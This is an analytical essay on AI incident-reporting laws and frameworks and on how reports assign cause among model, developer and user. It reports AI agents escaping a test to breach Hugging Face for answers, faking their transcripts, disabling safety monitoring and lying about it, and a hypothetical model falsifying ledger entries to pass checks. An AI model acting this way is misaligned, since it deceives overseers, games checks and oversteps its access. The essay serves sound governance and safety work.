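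An incident report can record who acted without blaming anyone. An aviation report records which pilot moved which control, because readers could learn little from knowing only that the nose went down. AI incident reports can likewise record what the model, the developer and the deployer each did.

The comparison with aviation fails in one respect, because an independent body investigates serious air accidents and takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that AI companies decide how, when and what to report. If the developer's report is the only evidence of how it trained a model, a rule that kept the report out of court could leave victims with no proof. It would be safer to protect companies from penalties for reporting and to provide that a report is not a confession, but to let courts use the facts in it.

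### What the schemes require

California's SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis by the California State Assembly sets out four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
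- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get round that developer's controls or monitoring

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Deception of the developer counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, define the term in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

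A California incident report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI. The developer does not have to say how it trained the model or what anyone had told the model to do.

The European Union's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, to report a serious incident to national authorities once they have established "a causal link" between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office.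 An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of certain fundamental rights.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It asks for far more detail than California does, including the chain of events, the model's part in it, and a causal analysis that covers the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

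The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria, most of them optional, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the data and the model. The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm that results directly or indirectly from "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system.

Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that. On 9 October 2026, the White House's task force on "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for advanced AI, responded that "SI companies must immediately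 disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement and notes that it mentions no penalties or means of enforcement.

| Scheme | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
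| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
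| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| OECD framework | None | Voluntary |
| White House task force | "Immediately" | Announced in October 2026, with no stated penalties |

California's reporting thresholds are so high that they have already excluded a major incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to get the test's answers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that state officials said this fell below the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to recommend a wider definition that would cover such incidents. In early December, he was planning a further order to let agencies speed up new AI rules, according to Wolffe's *With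 Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026).

The task force's statement also shows how learning from an incident and assigning blame for it can conflict within a single document. The task force demanded "immediate and full transparency", warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and called the model's use of government systems "fraudulent". Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a model that submitted a real form because the practice one was broken may not have had one. A company that expects officials to call its mistakes fraud has a reason to disclose less. In November the task force changed direction and urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

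### Duties that depend on who acted

Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's computers and disables them for a week. A criminal may have told it to, or it may have done so unprompted while working on the hospital's bills. Under the EU's definition, the developer must report the attack either way, because the attack only has to have led to the harm "directly or indirectly". The OECD's definition and the White House demand also apply whatever the cause.

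Only some of the incidents reportable under California's SB 53 require the model to have acted against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Loss of control and deception of the developer do, in effect. The theft of weights is reportable whatever the model did, provided that somebody is hurt. A mass poisoning in which the model gave expert help to a terrorist is also reportable. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by listing a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but the final law adopted California's wording.

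The clearest example of a definition that depends on who acted is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary American guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on training and testing advanced agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the resulting harm is not a control incident, though it may well be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

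This distinction is useful because a company that finds its agent obeying hidden commands needs to guard what the agent reads, while a company whose agent breaks in unprompted may need to retrain it. But a footnote in the guidance also classes the actions of an "intentionally backdoored model" as instructed. Such a model has been trained to misbehave when it meets a hidden signal. The agencies thus accept that training can direct an agent, at least when an adversary does the training.

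If that is right, the developer in the sales case directed its assistant to mislead customers. The assistant also broke no policy that the developer meant to enforce, so its lie is not a control incident. The false entries in the shortcut case probably are a control incident, since nobody directed the model to alter the ledger and doing so went beyond its task. A duty to report only uninstructed actions would therefore apply to the careless developer in the shortcut case but exempt the dishonest one in the sales case.

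Such a duty also requires a company to work out who acted before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information. They doubt that the Hugging Face breach met California's test for deception, partly because it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI recommends basing the duty on observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. The company would then record in its report whether the model had been instructed to do this, but would have to report either way.

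### Coding the cause of an incident

Researchers who compare hundreds of incidents need to reduce each to a few standard categories. The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2024, codes each risk by entity, intent and timing. The entity is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. The timing is before or after deployment. All three also have an "other" category for unclear cases. In the first version, which covered 777 risks from published sources, the coders attributed 51% to AI systems and 34% to humans. The researchers have since applied the same scheme to real incidents.

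The scheme is quick to use and good for finding broad patterns, but it records only one cause. In the sales case, a coder could accurately enter either an AI system acting after deployment, based on the lie, or a human acting before deployment, based on the reward. Intent is similarly hard to code in the shortcut case, because the altered totals were an expected outcome of the model's goal but not of the developer's. It would help to code such an incident twice, once for the harmful conduct and once for the training choice behind it.

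De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, try to identify the developer's part directly. They asked 202 workers which of two opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, an AI system should have for particular work tasks. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to narrow 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database to the 214 that had happened at work and involved those tasks. GPT-5 also judged from news reports whether the system had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened without it. By this test, unwanted traits caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%.

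The researchers also surveyed 197 developers. If developers preferred the trait that workers did not want, the researchers treated the trait as designed in and attributed the problem to developers. If both groups preferred the same trait, the researchers attributed the problem to other causes. The paper reports that developers accounted for 73.6% of the task occurrences with unwanted traits, although its counts, 293 out of 378, come to 77.5%.

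The rule uses what the people who make such systems are trying to achieve, which most incident reports omit. But as far as the study shows, the developers in the survey had not built the systems in the news. An engineer's statement that a recruitment tool should be fast is poor evidence of why another company's tool rejected someone.

Even with perfect evidence of what a developer wanted, the rule would have two flaws. First, it overlooks carelessness. It would get the sales case right, because the developer designed in something the customer did not want. But in the shortcut case, developer and customer both wanted honest records, so the rule would attribute the false entries to other causes, even though the developer had been warned about its reward. Second, the rule treats anyone who designed in a trait as responsible for whatever the trait leads to. In the legal incidents, the most common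 complaint was that imaginative systems made up references. A developer may want a writing tool to be imaginative without wanting it to invent court cases, and the lawyer who files them without checking has also contributed. The rule does not account for the lawyer or the firm that chose the tool.

### What readers infer

The facts in a report also influence whom its readers hold responsible. In five online experiments with British and American participants, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how far each party had caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they did not have to divide a fixed total as the mock jurors did. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen the goal and the method:

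| Version of the story | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and says to hack banks | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. They depended heavily on whether the user had specified the hacking, and hardly at all on whether the AI system had also chosen the goal. Reporting that "the agent hacked the accounts" without mentioning the instruction therefore omits the fact that most affected readers' judgments.

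Another experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, with no significant difference between the ratings. The law often distinguishes between a company that knew of a danger and one that never looked, so a report should say which it was. Adding the developer also lowered the ratings of the user, but not of the AI system.

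In the last experiment, some participants read about a language model that planned the attack and a separate tool that carried it out, while others read about a single system. When the AI had chosen to hack, splitting the work this way lowered the user's rating as a cause from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user did exactly the same thing in both versions. Report writers could reduce such effects by always listing the same parties in the same order, even when one of them did nothing relevant. The experiments measured reactions to very short stories, and professional incident investigators may be harder to sway.

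Human-like wording seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American participants several pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and another referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered harms involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. They also answered questions about topics such as human control and safety testing.

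The analysis covered 815 people, 97 of whom had instead read articles warning of catastrophe. Those articles changed people's views substantially. Human-like wording had little or no immediate effect.

Wording may still matter in an incident report. The participants read general explanations of AI, and the harms they judged were described separately, so nobody tested whether "the model lied" and "the system produced a false statement" lead to different verdicts on the same event. Developer and deployer also shared one place in the ranking. But the two studies together suggest that an editor with limited time should find out what the user asked for before choosing verbs.

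### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI has disclosed more about its agents' misconduct than any current law would have required. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It also told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but not about an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the break-in at Medicare.

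The Medicare portal break-in happened on 19 June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. For nearly three months, officials could not check the server for other damage or warn other agencies with similar portals. Most legal deadlines run from the day a company learns of an incident, so a report should record that date as well as the date of the incident. Without it, readers can't tell whether the company was slow to notice the problem or to disclose it, and these failures have different remedies.

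The Hugging Face disclosures were quicker but left important gaps. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later. OpenAI said it had switched off the usual safety filters and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, list what outsiders still could not tell, including what prompts and incentives the agents had and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company. If the test had rewarded correct answers regardless of how the agents got them, the breach would look much more like the shortcut case than the surprise case. According to LawAI, some of the roughly 1,200 agents involved had faked their own transcripts. An agent's record of what it did is therefore not always reliable, and an incident report should include whether other evidence confirms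 it.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported under the headline *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In each, an agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

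It was right to admit this. Over-persistence could explain why an agent removed a monitor in its way. It explains the false denial less naturally, unless the agent was also trying to avoid an interruption. OpenAI could test this by asking the agent about the monitoring after the task was over, when a lie would no longer help to finish it. "Benign" describes at most what the agent was trying to do. If OpenAI had trained agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks whatever stood in the way, the habit would still have come from OpenAI's choices.

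These cases also come close to California's description of a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. They would have been reportable only if they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company that regards the conduct as benign will think they did not. The company's own interpretation of the agent's motives would then determine whether it had to report. Reporting schemes should require the report first and treat such interpretations as open questions.

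### A report on the shortcut case

The report below adds invented details to the shortcut case. It gives the evidence for each entry so readers can see who supplied it.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The model altered entries from 2 to 27 March. The customer discovered this on 30 March and told the developer the next day. | Ledger's edit history; emails |
| Observed conduct | The model changed the amounts of 41 payments in the customer's ledger. It had read the correct amounts in the invoices beforehand. Each evening it reported that the totals agreed, without mentioning its changes. | Edit history; server logs; the model's reports |
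| Instructions and access granted | The customer told the model to make sure that the ledger balanced every evening. Nobody told it to alter past entries, or what to do if the totals disagreed. It could edit any entry without approval. | Customer's settings and instructions |
| Training history | The developer trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with a reward for passing automatic tests. Published work had warned that such rewards can teach cheating. The developer did not test the model on bookkeeping. Nobody retrained it after release. | Developer's training and test records |
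| Open questions | Had the staff who chose the reward read the warnings? Would the model have altered the entries if the developer had trained it with a different reward? Would it have done so if the customer had told it to report any mismatch? Has it altered other customers' records? | Developer to rerun the March work and contact other customers by 30 April |

The entry on conduct uses the word "changed", which nobody involved is likely to dispute. It also records that the model had read the correct amounts and did not mention its changes, because a reader needs these facts to judge whether it falsified the ledger.

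It seems likely that the reward led to the false entries, but the training history does not show this. The question remains open until the developer has compared the model with one it trained differently. If the comparison confirms the link, the developer can add the dated result to the report and leave the original entry in place, so readers can see what the developer knew at each stage.

Reports on the other cases would differ most in the field for training history. In the sales case, the field would record that the developer gave higher rewards to conversations in which the assistant misled customers. In the surprise case, it would record training against deception and many clean tests. Without that field, both reports would describe only a model that told somebody something false although nobody had instructed it to. The retraining case would need two training histories, one from the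 original developer and one from the debt-collection firm.

Developers will object that their training methods are trade secrets, so a regulator could receive the full report and publish a shorter one. LawAI suggests that developers should also have to preserve the evidence for five years. A customer that reports an incident usually can't fill in any of the training history. It should write "not known" and the date it asked the developer, so that nobody takes an empty field to mean that the training was sound.
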